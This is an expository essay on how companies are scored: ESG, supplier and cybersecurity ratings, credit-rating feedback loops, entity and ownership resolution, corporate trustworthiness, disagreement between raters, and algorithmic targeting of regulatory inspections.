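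In certain predefined situations, a committee reviews the rescaled score and can change it. MSCI's rating thus combines a formula with a committee, which the credit market uses separately. A working paper argues that companies cluster close to the boundaries between grades, which might suggest that the committee moves them across. MSCI rejects this argument and says that the current scores of roughly 9,000 companies show no such pattern.

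In MSCI's simulations of the March 2026 revision, about 37% of companies changed grade, though few moved by more than one letter. MSCI attributes about 26 of those percentage points to the new model and the other 11 to new data, so roughly a quarter of all rated companies would get a different letter because MSCI changed its method. However, between 25% and 37% of companies also changed grade in earlier years, and MSCI says this release combined changes it would normally have spread out.

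### Supplier risk: documents from inside, scans from outside

EcoVadis, a French company, rates suppliers mainly on evidence they provide themselves. A supplier, often at the request of a large customer, fills in a questionnaire and uploads documents to support its answers. *Ratings Methodology Overview and Principles*, by EcoVadis (2026), lists 21 criteria in four areas: the environment, labour and human rights, ethics, and sustainable procurement. EcoVadis also uses certificates from third parties and monitors more than 100,000 outside sources, such as news reports and watchlists.

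EcoVadis (2026) states in its scoring principles that the rated company must supply evidence such as policies, certificates and figures, and that the rating measures the quality of the company's sustainability management system. A small factory whose owner checks every machine herself may score badly because she keeps no record of the checks, while a larger competitor with a sustainability department will have the right documents even if its factory workers have never read them. Certificates for management systems have the same weakness, although an auditor normally visits the site.

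Cybersecurity raters such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard assess a supplier from outside, without needing its cooperation. They first work out which websites and internet addresses belong to the supplier. This is entity resolution again, and mistakes here lead to disputes. Then they scan those addresses for signs of poor security, such as out-of-date software, badly configured email or machines that contact servers run by criminals. They weight the findings and combine them into a grade. BitSight's scale runs from 250 to 900, and a higher score is better.

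Because the scans run all the time, a buyer can monitor thousands of suppliers and see a problem soon after it appears. But a scan covers only what is visible from the internet. It may find a login page without showing whether employees need more than a password to get in, and it can't show whether the company has working backups.

### A rating programme for hospital suppliers

*Measurability*, by Yurcik, North and colleagues, describes how they used such ratings in American healthcare. The lead author works at the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, but the paper doesn't represent the government's views. BitSight's engineers processed the ratings under an agreement with the University of Illinois, and the company didn't fund the project.

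The programme started with hospitals because nearly every part of the healthcare system connects to them. Contractors that work inside a hospital's security boundary count as part of the hospital. Any other contractor is a "third party", to be assessed and then monitored continuously, and its own suppliers are "fourth parties".

Finding all these companies is hard. A hospital can add each supplier when its contract comes up for renewal, which is slow but eventually covers everyone. It can instead start with the suppliers it thinks are riskiest, but it often can't identify them before assessing them. Fourth parties are even harder to find because the hospital has no contract with them. Yurcik and colleagues suggest asking suppliers about them and, where it is safe, blocking a suspected connection to see what stops working.

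Analysts see each company's current rating beside a line showing how it changed over the past year, because they consider the trend more important than any single day's rating. Another display shows a hospital system's fourth-party suppliers as rectangles, coloured by rating and sized by market share.

The February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare shows why the market shares matter. The company ran one of only two major networks for processing American pharmacy claims, yet most healthcare providers had not known it existed. Attackers got in with an employee's stolen credentials, and the resulting outage disrupted prescriptions for weeks. Change Healthcare's parent company had to provide $8.5 billion in emergency loans to providers, and the breach exposed the health information of 190 million people.

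The authors rely mainly on this case to argue for continuous ratings, but it supports only part of their programme. They blame the breach on stolen credentials, the lack of multi-factor authentication and outdated backups, all of which an outside scan could easily miss. A hospital also couldn't have checked the rating of a company it had never heard of. Ratings estimate how likely a breach is, not how much damage it would do, and the damage here was so great because half the country depended on one company. Mapping suppliers and their market shares addresses that dependence much more directly than scoring them does.

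The paper measures success in rating points. If a hospital spends $1 million on improving its suppliers' security and their rating rises by 100 points, each point has cost $10,000. The paper calls this a return on investment, but it is a cost per point. Whether the money is well spent depends on how many breaches 100 points prevent, and the paper reports no figures for breaches before and after the programme. It does cite one study, by Choi and Johnson (2021), which found that hospitals with lower ratings were more likely to suffer data breaches. That is decent evidence that the ratings are informative, but raising a rating may not prevent breaches, because a supplier might fix the easily fixed faults that a scan detects and leave the serious ones.

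### Where AI already does part of the work

In a presentation, MSCI credits advances in AI for its ability to process data and deliver it at scale. It now updates more than 2.3 million data values in an average month and recalculates scores every week. Previously, a firm's score might not have reflected new data until MSCI fully reassessed the firm.

With faster updates, a company close to a boundary could move back and forth between two grades because of trivial changes, so MSCI introduced a buffer of 0.1 points on either side of each boundary. A company rated AAA keeps that grade until its score falls below 8.471, although the boundary is 8.571. Two companies in the same industry can therefore both score 8.5 and have different grades if one was previously AAA and the other AA.

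It is less clear how far AI has moved from collecting facts to judging them. Under the 2024 method, people collected the data and scored the indicators, deciding, for example, whether a data protection policy deserved a 5 or a 10. The presentation mentions AI only in connection with data processing. The legal notice in MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026) is broader and states that MSCI may use AI "to help generate content and output". EcoVadis's overview refers to "technology" alongside expert analysis, which is too vague to show what role AI plays, if any.

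European law should make this clearer. ESG raters that operate in the EU now need authorisation from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, and Morningstar Sustainalytics (2026), one of the largest, announced in July that it would apply. The rules, in a text published by Lexaris, require raters to disclose any use of AI in collecting data or rating, along with its current limitations and risks. MSCI's *Mandatory Regulatory Disclosures Policy* (2026) commits the company to mentioning any such use publicly and explaining it more fully to customers and rated companies. The policy also covers the limits of MSCI's data and methods in general, but it doesn't specifically mention the limitations and risks of AI.

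### What could prove a score wrong

| Score | What it is meant to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency credit rating | Ability and willingness to repay, relative to other borrowers | Borrowers with high grades default as often as those with low grades |
| Z-score | Risk of bankruptcy | Many companies above 2.99 fail, or most below 1.81 survive |
| PAYDEX | Past promptness in paying suppliers | Invoices and bank records show different payment dates |
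| MSCI ESG rating | Management of financial ESG risks, relative to the industry | Highly rated companies lose as much from these risks as low-rated ones in the same industry |
| EcoVadis rating | Quality of the sustainability management system | Inspectors find that the documented practices don't exist |
| Cybersecurity rating | Security performance | Breaches are as common among companies with high ratings as among those with low ones |

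One surprising failure proves little about most of these scores. If a grade implies that one in a hundred companies will default each year, some defaults are expected. Testing a score therefore requires many companies and a clear event, and credit raters have both. A missed bond payment happens on a known date, and lenders have good reason to notice it.

Breaches are harder to count because some companies never discover them and others don't disclose them. A supplier with good monitoring may even report more breaches than a careless one. Choi and Johnson's study shows that cybersecurity ratings can still be tested, but a comparison is only as reliable as the record of breaches it uses.

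With ESG ratings, it is hard even to agree on what event the rating should predict. Suppose a chemical company rated AAA by MSCI has a disastrous leak and its shares collapse. MSCI could reply that the company had managed its risks better than its competitors and was unlucky, and this might be true. A fair test would compare losses across many companies, but someone would first have to decide which losses count as ESG losses and how many years to wait. MSCI's own weights cover risks with horizons from under two years to more than five. Two raters who differ on what to measure can also disagree about a company without either being wrong.

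An EcoVadis rating is easier to check for one supplier than for a thousand, because an inspector can visit the factory and see whether the practices described in the documents exist. But a fatal accident there would not by itself show that the rating was wrong, since people can still die in a factory with a well-documented safety system.

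## How judging an organization differs from judging a person

Some of the reasoning behind consumer credit scoring, the kind most people know, also applies to firms. But unlike a person, a company can merge with another or dissolve and start again as a new one. A company also acts through many people, and it can fail simply because its lenders and suppliers expect it to.

### Where one company ends and another begins

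In January 2009 an English court ordered the liquidation of Taylor & Son Limited, a company in Manchester. The order didn't include the company's registration number. An examiner at Companies House, the UK's official register of companies, looked up the name and recorded the order against Taylor & Sons Limited, an unrelated steel fabricator in South Wales. According to *Sebry v Companies House* (2015), the High Court judgment in the lawsuit that followed, the examiner had more than thirty years' experience and processed about 200 documents that day. Companies House had a written policy that staff should reject orders without a number, but managers had never made clear that it was binding.

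Mistaken identity happens to people too. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) give the example of two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who are both named Khalid Mehmood. They tested how well software can tell whether two records of people, companies or ships refer to the same one. The best language model scored 99.0% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false matches, while the older rule-based software scored 91.3%. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because about a third of the pairs are matches that follow automatically from other matches. Language models may also help when a company changes its name or legal form, which defeats software that only compares spelling, as *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (2025) points out.

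Ownership is harder to determine, and it has no real counterpart for people. A subsidiary and its parent are separate legal entities, so a rater can identify both correctly and still not know that one owns the other. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, built a test from US federal contract data, in which suppliers name their ultimate parent. In 23.5% of the links between a subsidiary and its parent, the two names shared no distinctive word. Blue Aerospace, for example, belongs to HEICO. Gupta tried five ways of comparing names, including a small neural network that compares meanings, and none found more than 4.7% of these links.

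A large language model might do better, because it may have learned about some acquisitions in training or could search company filings. But it has to be given the right pair of companies to compare. The 114,230 suppliers in the data form about 6.5 billion pairs, so software normally picks out likely candidates first. Even when Gupta combined seven methods of doing this, the methods missed 93.2% of the links between companies with unrelated names. The official data is also unreliable. Gupta compared two versions of it for 248 suppliers and found substantively different parents in 18.5% of cases. One entry listed a moving company as the parent of 103 waste-management entities.

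Suppose the rater correctly identifies a subsidiary's parent, and the subsidiary has a clean record but the parent has a terrible one. Whether the parent's record should count depends on what the score is for. If the same managers set the safety rules for both companies, the parent's accidents are relevant to a safety score. They matter less to a credit score, since lenders to one company normally have no claim on the other's assets. A rater that always merges the records will blame some factories for accidents at unrelated sites, while one that never merges them will miss a pattern across the whole group.

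Some companies dissolve to escape their records. American regulators call trucking companies that do this "chameleon carriers". They reopen under a new name or registration number, often with the same trucks, managers, drivers and addresses, according to *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces SAFE Act to Combat Chameleon Carriers* (2026). For *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), the GAO, Congress's audit office, searched for new applicants whose registration details matched those of an earlier company that had a motive to hide, such as a history of safety violations. It found 1,136 such applicants for 2010, up from 759 for 2005. Of these applicants, 18% had severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants.

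The old company's record was therefore informative about the new one, even though the two were legally separate. But GAO didn't establish that each of these applicants was a chameleon, and most had no severe crash. An honest buyer who takes over a bankrupt company's trucks and yard could also match. Matching can also miss chameleons. In an earlier audit of bus companies, GAO warned that its method couldn't detect minor spelling changes.

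The regulator extended its screening to all new trucking companies in 2016, but the problem persists. The US Transportation Department's watchdog referred 20 cases for prosecution in six months, and reincarnated trucking companies were among the issues (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months*).

### Specialists and small numbers

A company can hire people to manage its score, which few individual borrowers could afford. In Zhejiang's scores, listed companies already had nearly all the points for avoiding misconduct, but Lin and Milhaupt found that they had, on average, only 38.25% of the points for Social Responsibility and 1.25% of those in its charity component. A specialist would therefore raise a company's score more by arranging donations and applying for awards than by improving safety. But China also intends to score businesses as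 small as "the corner barbershop", where nobody would have time to spare for award applications.

Large companies are also hard to compare with one another. A bank can compare a mortgage applicant with millions of other borrowers, many thousands of whom have defaulted. Nobody could do this for Change Healthcare, because it had one major competitor and serious failures among such companies are rare. But barbershops are numerous and fairly alike. In both respects, a small business is more like a person than a multinational.

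A rater can't simply accept a few mistakes about the largest firms, because so much money depends on those firms. In the federal contract data, 1% of the links between parents and subsidiaries account for 77.4% of the contract value, so a method can be right about nearly all suppliers and still be wrong about most of the spending.

### How a score can cause what it predicts

Companies House published the false report about Taylor & Sons on 20 February 2009. The company entered administration, a British insolvency procedure, on 9 April. The High Court of Justice found that the false report was the reason.

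Companies House corrected its website on 23 February, as soon as the company's solicitor complained. But it also sold data feeds to credit agencies and other businesses. It corrected one feed on 10 March, but entries in two others couldn't be altered, so they stayed wrong until the company failed. Suppliers that had given the company a month or more to pay now wanted their money at once. One refused to supply work gloves until the company had settled everything it owed. The company made about £794,000 in unplanned payments, more than the £750,000 of extra credit its bank had formally granted the day before the error. The bank then refused to lend more.

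*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines performative prediction as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality. It can affect people as well as companies. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a borrower who becomes more likely to default because their loan has a higher interest rate. Companies are especially exposed because many have to keep renewing their debts and some contracts tie the interest rate to the borrower's rating. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a 2002 Moody's survey in which 87.5% of companies reported that their financial contracts contained terms triggered by ratings.

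An invented company shows how the loop works. It owes $100 million and must renew the debt every year at an interest rate that depends on its grade. Its yearly cash before interest is equally likely to be any amount from $5.6 million to $45.6 million, and it defaults if that cash doesn't cover the interest. Its chance of default is therefore (interest − 5.6) / 40, with interest in millions of dollars.

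| Grade | Chance of default the grade stands for | Interest | Chance of default at that interest | The same, after cash falls by $0.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Under 2% | $6 million | 1% | 2.75% |
| Middle | 2% to under 5% | $7 million | 3.5% | 5.25% |
| Low | 5% or more | $8 million | 6% | 7.75% |

At first, all three grades are accurate. The company's chance of default is 1% if the rater gives it a high grade and 6% if the rater gives it a low one, and each figure fits its grade. The rater would pass a test of accuracy either way, but the company is six times as likely to default if it gets the low grade.

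Suppose the company starts with a high grade and loses a small contract, so that every possible amount of cash falls by $0.7 million. Its chance of default rises to 2.75%, which is too high for that grade, so the rater moves it to the middle grade. Its interest then rises to $7 million, and its chance of default rises to 5.25%. That is too high for the middle grade, so the rater downgrades the company again, and the chance of default settles at 7.75%. Of the total increase of 6.75 percentage points, the lost contract caused 1.75 and the higher interest caused 5.

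Manso proves a more general version of this result. When more than one rating would be accurate, a small shock can lower a company's rating by several grades or even cause immediate default, sometimes called a "credit-cliff dynamic". In his main numerical example, expected bankruptcy losses are about 10% of the company's assets under the harshest accurate ratings and close to zero under the most lenient. He concludes that raters should consider a borrower's survival as well as accuracy, and that a small fee from the borrower would give them a reason to. The same fee would also give them a reason to rate the borrower too favorably. Manso acknowledges this but thinks the distortion would be small if the rater valued its reputation much more than the fee.

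The effect is difficult to measure because agencies tend to downgrade companies that are already in trouble. Carvalho, Laux and Pereira (2014), in *Is There a Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Credit Rating Announcements?*, tried to separate the effect of a downgrade from that of existing trouble by several statistical methods, including matching downgraded companies with similar ones. They estimate that a fall from investment grade to speculative grade raises the probability of default within a year by at least 3%, and that a fall from speculative to highly speculative grade raises it by at least 12.13%. They acknowledge that the agencies may have had private information about coming defaults, in which case some of the apparent effect is good forecasting.

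Other evidence suggests that the loop is real but far from inevitable. *Feedback Effects of Rating Downgrades* found significant losses from the downgrade itself for only a third of the American companies it studied. Bedendo and Siming, in *The mitigating effect*, found that among companies with speculative ratings, those that borrowed mainly from banks had to reduce their debts less after a downgrade and invested more than those that relied on other lenders.

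### What "trustworthy" refers to

China's social credit system is supposed to measure companies' trustworthiness, which Lin and Milhaupt explain as roughly "compliance with obligations". But a company's conduct is the conduct of its directors and employees, who may disagree with one another and eventually leave. A rater therefore has to decide exactly what its score describes.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a company itself can be blamed for what it does. Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can have its own intentions because it has an internal decision structure, meaning rules about who decides what and which decisions count as the company's. Manuel Velasquez objected that only human beings carry out a company's acts, and that blaming the company can let the people responsible escape blame.

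Christian List and Philip Pettit defended the idea of corporate agents in *Group Agency* (2011), partly with a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors must decide whether to buy a guard for a machine. They agree that the company should buy it if the machine is dangerous and the guard would work.

| | Is the machine dangerous? | Would the guard work? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
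| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. To act consistently, the company must go against the majority on at least one question. It might buy the guard even though two of its three directors oppose it. List and Pettit conclude that we can't always infer a company's judgments from those of its members, so it makes sense to treat the company as an agent in its own right.

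This matters for scoring because a company's people can change while its procedures stay the same. A company might fire the managers who hid its accidents but keep the bonus scheme that rewarded them for doing so. A rater that judges the company by its people would then trust it more, but one that judges it by its procedures would not. A chameleon carrier is the reverse case, since it has a new legal identity but the same managers. Zhejiang's scoring model mixes the two approaches by deducting points both for the company's own fines and for court judgments that its directors have ignored.

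Katherine Hawley argues in *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019) that being trustworthy is a matter of avoiding unfulfilled commitments. A company can make commitments that outlast whoever signed them, so a rater can count the ones it kept and the ones it broke without settling whether it has a mind. By this standard, a payment record is decent evidence and government awards are much weaker. Lin and Milhaupt found no sign that the politically connected companies that received such awards had better compliance records.

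A lender may need only a company's record of keeping its promises. That record is not enough to justify punishment, because anyone who blacklists a company for misconduct should be able to say who did wrong and whether the penalty will reach them.

### Do companies need fewer protections than people?

Many people think it obvious that a rater owes less to a company than to a person. The argument goes roughly like this:

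1. Limits on scoring people, such as restrictions on the data a rater may collect, exist mainly to protect dignity and privacy.
2. Only beings with feelings and a private life have dignity and privacy of this kind.
3. A company has neither feelings nor a private life, even if it is an agent in List and Pettit's sense.
4. Such limits have a cost, because they make it harder to find companies that are unsafe or about to fail.
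5. Companies should therefore have fewer protections than people.

Supporters of the strongest version of this argument accept that a bad score can hurt a company. But they consider the harm financial, so money can repair it, and they weigh it against the harm to everyone who would be denied the information. For example, a trucking company that could hide its crashes would endanger other people on the road. Supporters can still insist that scores be accurate, because they claim only that companies need fewer protections than people.

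The argument fails for sole traders. A self-employed plumber and her business are legally the same person, so a score based on her unpaid bills is a score of her. Even when the business is a separate company, a rater may also assess the owner. FICO's score for the SBA used data from consumer credit bureaus, so an owner's personal debts could affect the company's loan.

Workers and owners also bear the losses. More than 250 employees of Taylor & Sons lost their jobs, according to Oxford University Press. A defender of the argument can say that shareholders chose to take a risk and could have invested in many companies. Employees can't diversify in the same way, and compensation paid to the company years later doesn't restore their jobs. Still, an accurate bad score can lead to job losses too. Employees' interests are a good reason to prevent mistakes and correct them quickly, but not to let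 companies keep their records secret.

Managers may suffer more directly. When a Chinese authority blacklists a company, it also blacklists those directly responsible for the offence and the legal representative, the person registered as acting on the company's behalf. Someone who did nothing wrong could therefore be listed because of their position. Tracking individuals has a serious purpose, because if only the company had a record, its managers could close it and open another, as chameleon carriers do. But as a rater gets better at catching managers who do this, its system becomes more a way of scoring people, and it can rely less on the claim that companies have no private life.

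The usual reply to these objections is that companies have accepted closer scrutiny in exchange for the privilege of limited liability. Shareholders can lose what they invested but normally don't have to pay the company's other debts. Creditors bear the rest of the loss, so they have a good claim to see the accounts. The head of Companies House told a parliamentary committee in 2008 that companies provide information "in return for that limited liability status". Market power is another reason for scrutiny, since pharmacies could not do without Change Healthcare as easily as a customer can leave a bad barbershop.

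This is a convincing case for making companies disclose more than people do. It doesn't apply to the self-employed plumber, who has neither limited liability nor market power. It also doesn't excuse mistakes, since a false report that a company is in liquidation is of no use to creditors. Market power may make mistakes easier to survive. The judge in the Taylor & Sons case thought that news reports would quickly correct such a rumour about a multinational, and that a tiny company could speak to everyone who mattered. He considered a medium-sized company the most vulnerable, because it is well known enough for the rumour to spread but not big enough for people to doubt it.

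## Accuracy and disagreement between raters

Anyone could check whether a court had ordered the liquidation of Taylor & Sons. Most firm scores are harder to check, so people often compare one rater's score with another's instead. This is useful but can't show whether either score is right.

A score is reliable if different raters, or the same rater on different days, reach about the same result for the same company. It is valid if it tracks what the rater wants to measure. Reliable scores can still be invalid, because raters may share a mistake. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all rated the energy company Enron as investment grade until 28 November 2001, four days before it filed for bankruptcy. All three had worked from accounts that hid much of Enron's debt.

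### Six ESG raters and 924 companies

ESG raters agree much less than credit raters do. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that Sustainalytics, MSCI, S&P Global, Moody's ESG, Refinitiv and KLD gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. The paper's figure for credit ratings, calculated from older data, was 0.99. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters, was 0.55 for the ESG ratings, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

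Raters disagree so much that a company can be in Sustainalytics' top 10% and below average according to another rater. Two funds that promise to buy only top-rated companies may therefore hold quite different ones.

The raters agreed least about governance, where the average correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.42 for social matters and 0.53 for the environment. This is surprising because some facts about governance are public. For example, scores for whether the chief executive also chairs the board, a yes-or-no question, had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG tended to reach opposite conclusions.

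A simple model gives a rough idea of what a correlation of 0.54 implies about accuracy. Suppose each score is the true value T plus an error e, and the two raters' errors are equally large and unrelated to each other or to T. The correlation between the raters is then

r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much something varies between companies. Each rater's correlation with the truth is √r, or about 0.73 here. The real figure would be lower if the raters shared errors, as the credit agencies did with Enron. The model also assumes that all six raters want to measure the same thing, which is doubtful, since raters differ on what ESG performance means.

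### Scope, measurement and weight

Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources. Scope divergence arises when one rater counts something that another ignores, measurement divergence when both measure the same thing differently, and weight divergence when they give it different importance.

Two imaginary raters, A and B, score the same manufacturer in points above or below the average company. Rater A measures safety by recorded injuries, and rater B measures it by lawsuits from injured workers. Only B considers lobbying.

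| Category | A's score | A's weight | Contribution | B's score | B's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +20 | 50% | +10 | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Emissions | +10 | 50% | +5 | +10 | 50% | +5 |
| Lobbying | | | | −20 | 20% | −4 |
| Total | | | +15 | | | +1 |

The two raters' scores differ by 14 points. Lobbying accounts for 4 of those points, which is the effect of scope. To isolate measurement, we give both raters the same weights on the categories they share, 40% for safety and 50% for emissions, which are halfway between their own. Rater A's total on those categories becomes 0.4 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 13 and rater B's becomes 0.4 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so measurement accounts for 8 points. The remaining 2 points come from the weights, so the raters would still be 12 points apart if they agreed on weights.

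The real calculation was much larger but followed the same logic. The six raters used 709 indicators in total, which the authors sorted into 64 categories, such as water and product safety. For each rater, they averaged the indicators in each category and estimated the weights that best reproduced the published ratings. These estimates explained 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and at least 90% for the other five. On average across the 15 pairs of raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

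The most useful result is that differences in weights account for only a small share of the disagreement. Raters who adopted identical weights would still disagree about most companies because they start from different data. However, a change of weights can push a particular supplier below a threshold.

The 56% figure for measurement depends on how broad the categories are. One rater may judge labour practices by how many workers leave and another by how many sue. Berg and colleagues count this as a difference in measurement, but it could reasonably be called a difference in scope, since the raters are looking at different things. They acknowledge that if only identical indicators counted as shared, all of the disagreement would be about scope. When they used a different set of 26 broader categories, the share for measurement rose to 60%. With another statistical method, scope mattered as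 much as measurement, while weights still mattered little.

The averages also hide large differences between pairs of raters. Scope accounted for 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, which belonged to the same company and probably used similar data. Measurement accounted for 79% of the disagreement between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv. MSCI is unusual because none of the other raters has an equivalent of its exposure scores. The ratings are also old. Data from 2017 gave similar results, but MSCI has since revised its model.

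### The rater effect

Some of the differences in measurement follow a pattern. A rater that scores a company highly on water use, for example, is also likely to score it highly on labour practices. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, and psychologists know it as the halo effect.

To measure the rater effect, they calculated how much of the variation in category scores a few facts could explain. The company being scored explained 22%. Adding which rater had scored which company raised this by 16 percentage points, to 38%. The increase was 15 points when they also allowed for companies being better in some categories than in others. If a well-run company deserves high marks for everything, all the raters should tend to give it high marks, and the calculation attributes that to the company. The rater effect reflects one rater's tendency to score a company higher than the others do.

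The researchers suggest that a rater's opinion of a company may carry over from one category to another because raters assign each analyst a set of companies instead of a set of topics. An analyst who admires a company's climate policy may then score its labour record generously. Another possible cause, according to S&P Global, is that some raters can't give a good score on an indicator if the company left the matching question blank. A company that ignores the questionnaire would then lose points in many categories, whatever its conduct. Commercial incentives might also play a part, but the study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

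A rating built from dozens of categories may contain much less independent evidence than it appears to. A tenth of S&P Global's categories were enough to explain 75% of its rating. Averaging more categories from the same rater doesn't help if one analyst's opinion has pushed them all in the same direction. Averaging several raters should help more, though Berg and colleagues warn that the errors may not cancel out.

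### Is there a signal?

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) estimate in *The Signal in the Noise* that noise makes up more than 60% of an ESG rating, but they argue that the rest contains useful information. They reject the views of some critics, who have concluded from the disagreement between raters that investors should ignore the ratings or that regulators should standardize them.

Their evidence comes from companies' stock returns. Random error in a measure weakens its apparent relationship with anything else, so they tried to remove the error by predicting one rater's scores from those of up to seven others, which kept only what the raters had in common. When they used these predictions in place of the original scores, the estimated relationship with stock returns more than doubled and became statistically significant.

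This is good evidence that the ratings aren't random, but weaker evidence that they are valid. The method works only if the raters' errors are unrelated, but several raters may have believed the same flattering sustainability report. Even a perfect relationship between the ratings and stock returns wouldn't show that highly rated companies treat their workers well.

The argument against standardizing is stronger, and it shows why reliability and validity can conflict. If regulators made every rater judge discrimination by the share of women in management, the raters would agree almost perfectly. But a company could promote enough women to score well and still mistreat the rest, so it would, in the authors' words, "hit the target, but miss the point". They add that a standard formula would be hard to improve once adopted, and that no single set of weights can represent people who care about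 different things.

*Aggregate Confusion* favors having regulators standardize what companies disclose, make raters explain their methods and require all raters to use the same categories. Common disclosure would at least reduce disagreement about facts, which is a large part of the problem. Current disclosure falls far short of this. Even for carbon dioxide, which many people consider the easiest item to measure, about 80% of one major provider's figures for companies' own operations and purchased energy were estimates, as were 95% of those for supply chains and other indirect sources. Berg (2025), in a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, expects the ratings to keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome.

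### What inspectors find

A regulator that scores firms to decide which to inspect can check the scores against what its inspectors find. Studies of such scores provide the strongest evidence for scoring firms by algorithm.

Under the Clean Water Act, American regulators oversee more than 300,000 facilities and inspect fewer than 10% of them in a year. Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks, then graduate students at Stanford, trained models on past inspections to predict which facilities would fail, using information such as location, industry and inspection history. They gave every facility a risk score, including those never inspected, and simulated four ways of using the scores. According to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring*, regulators were predicted to catch up to seven times as many violations as under existing practice if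 they faced few constraints, and about twice as many under more realistic constraints.

However, no inspector visited a site for this study. The study used the models both to select facilities for inspection and to estimate how many would fail, so if the scores were wrong for uninspected facilities, the predicted gains would be wrong too.

A field test of hazardous waste inspections avoided that problem. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and researchers built a model to find severe violations, and the EPA and the model each chose half of the facilities to inspect (Bay Area Science). In preliminary results from the University of Chicago (2019), inspectors found severe violations at 22% of the sites the EPA chose and 40% of those the model chose. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* reports a 79% improvement, more than the 46% the researchers had predicted from past data.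 The EPA then adopted the model for hazardous waste inspections nationwide, according to the university's E&E Lab.

That result is impressive for choosing which sites to inspect. It doesn't show that the model could fairly decide whom to punish, because 60% of the sites it chose in the preliminary results had no severe violation. The test also measured how many violations inspectors found, and finding violations is only a means of preventing harm.

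Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, measured harm more directly. They studied the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, which used to list workplaces with high reported injury rates for inspection. When a local office couldn't visit its whole list, software chose some workplaces at random, so the researchers could compare these with similar workplaces that weren't chosen. Their sample had 16,141 entries from the 2001 to 2010 lists, of which OSHA had assigned 6,977 to inspection. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

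They then asked whether OSHA could have made better choices about where to inspect. One model predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another estimated how many an inspection would prevent. The two models can rank workplaces differently. If an inspection would prevent 1 of 20 injuries at a sawmill but 3 of 10 at a warehouse, the inspector should go to the warehouse, even though the sawmill has more injuries. The models' inputs included past injuries, industry, size and the workplace's PAYDEX score. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on half of the sample and tested them on the other half.

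OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries could have prevented nearly as many. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, puts the possible gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade.

OSHA never used these rules, so the gains are estimates. They are more credible than the Clean Water Act figures because random assignment let the researchers measure the effect of inspections at the kinds of workplace the models would have selected. The method also worked when the researchers trained the models on the lists for 2001 to 2006 and applied them to later years, although the estimates were less precise. But every workplace in the sample had a high injury rate and most had at least 40 employees, so the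 results may not apply to a small workshop.

Employers also reported the injuries themselves. In their appendix, Johnson and colleagues note that OSHA's audits found little misreporting, though other research suggests that some injuries go unrecorded. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that follow all the rules, while dangerous firms with inaccurate reports escape inspection. A model trained on the same reports could misdirect inspectors in the same way.

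### Only inspected firms can be caught

A compliance score based on past violations partly reflects where inspectors went. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, which arises when the outcome is known only for cases that someone chose to check. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing and credit among the fields where it occurs. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

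Suppose a city has 1,000 garages and 1,000 bakeries, and 10% of each break a safety rule. Inspectors visit 500 garages and 50 bakeries at random and notice every violation. They record 50 violations at garages and five at bakeries, so a score that counts past violations makes garages look ten times as risky. If the city responds by moving visits from bakeries to garages, next year's records will make the difference look even bigger.

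Dividing violations by visits solves this problem, since the rate is 10% for both trades. This works only because the inspectors chose at random within each trade. If they had instead gone to the 50 bakeries with the most complaints, they might have found 20 violations, a rate of 40%. Among the 950 bakeries they didn't visit, 80 would be breaking the rule, or about 8%. A model trained on the visited bakeries could greatly overestimate the risk at the others, unless its training data included the complaints.

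The same bias can enter any firm score that uses official penalties. Zhejiang's model deducted points for penalties, so a careless company in a district with frequent inspections would score worse than an equally careless one in a district with fewer. A company may also have a clean record only because no one inspected it. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog*, cites the EPA's inspector general as finding that a fifth of America's large hazardous waste generators went without an inspection from 2020 to 2024.

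Inspectors also differ in how strict they are. *Beyond Ads* (2021) warns that an algorithm trained on their findings may send more inspections to the areas with the strictest inspectors. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021) explains that Chicago's model predicts the chance of a critical violation partly from which group of inspectors will make the visit. This probably makes the prediction more accurate, because a strict inspector is more likely to report a violation. But two equally clean kitchens can then get different risk scores, so the score may be a poor measure of hygiene even if it accurately predicts what the inspector will report.

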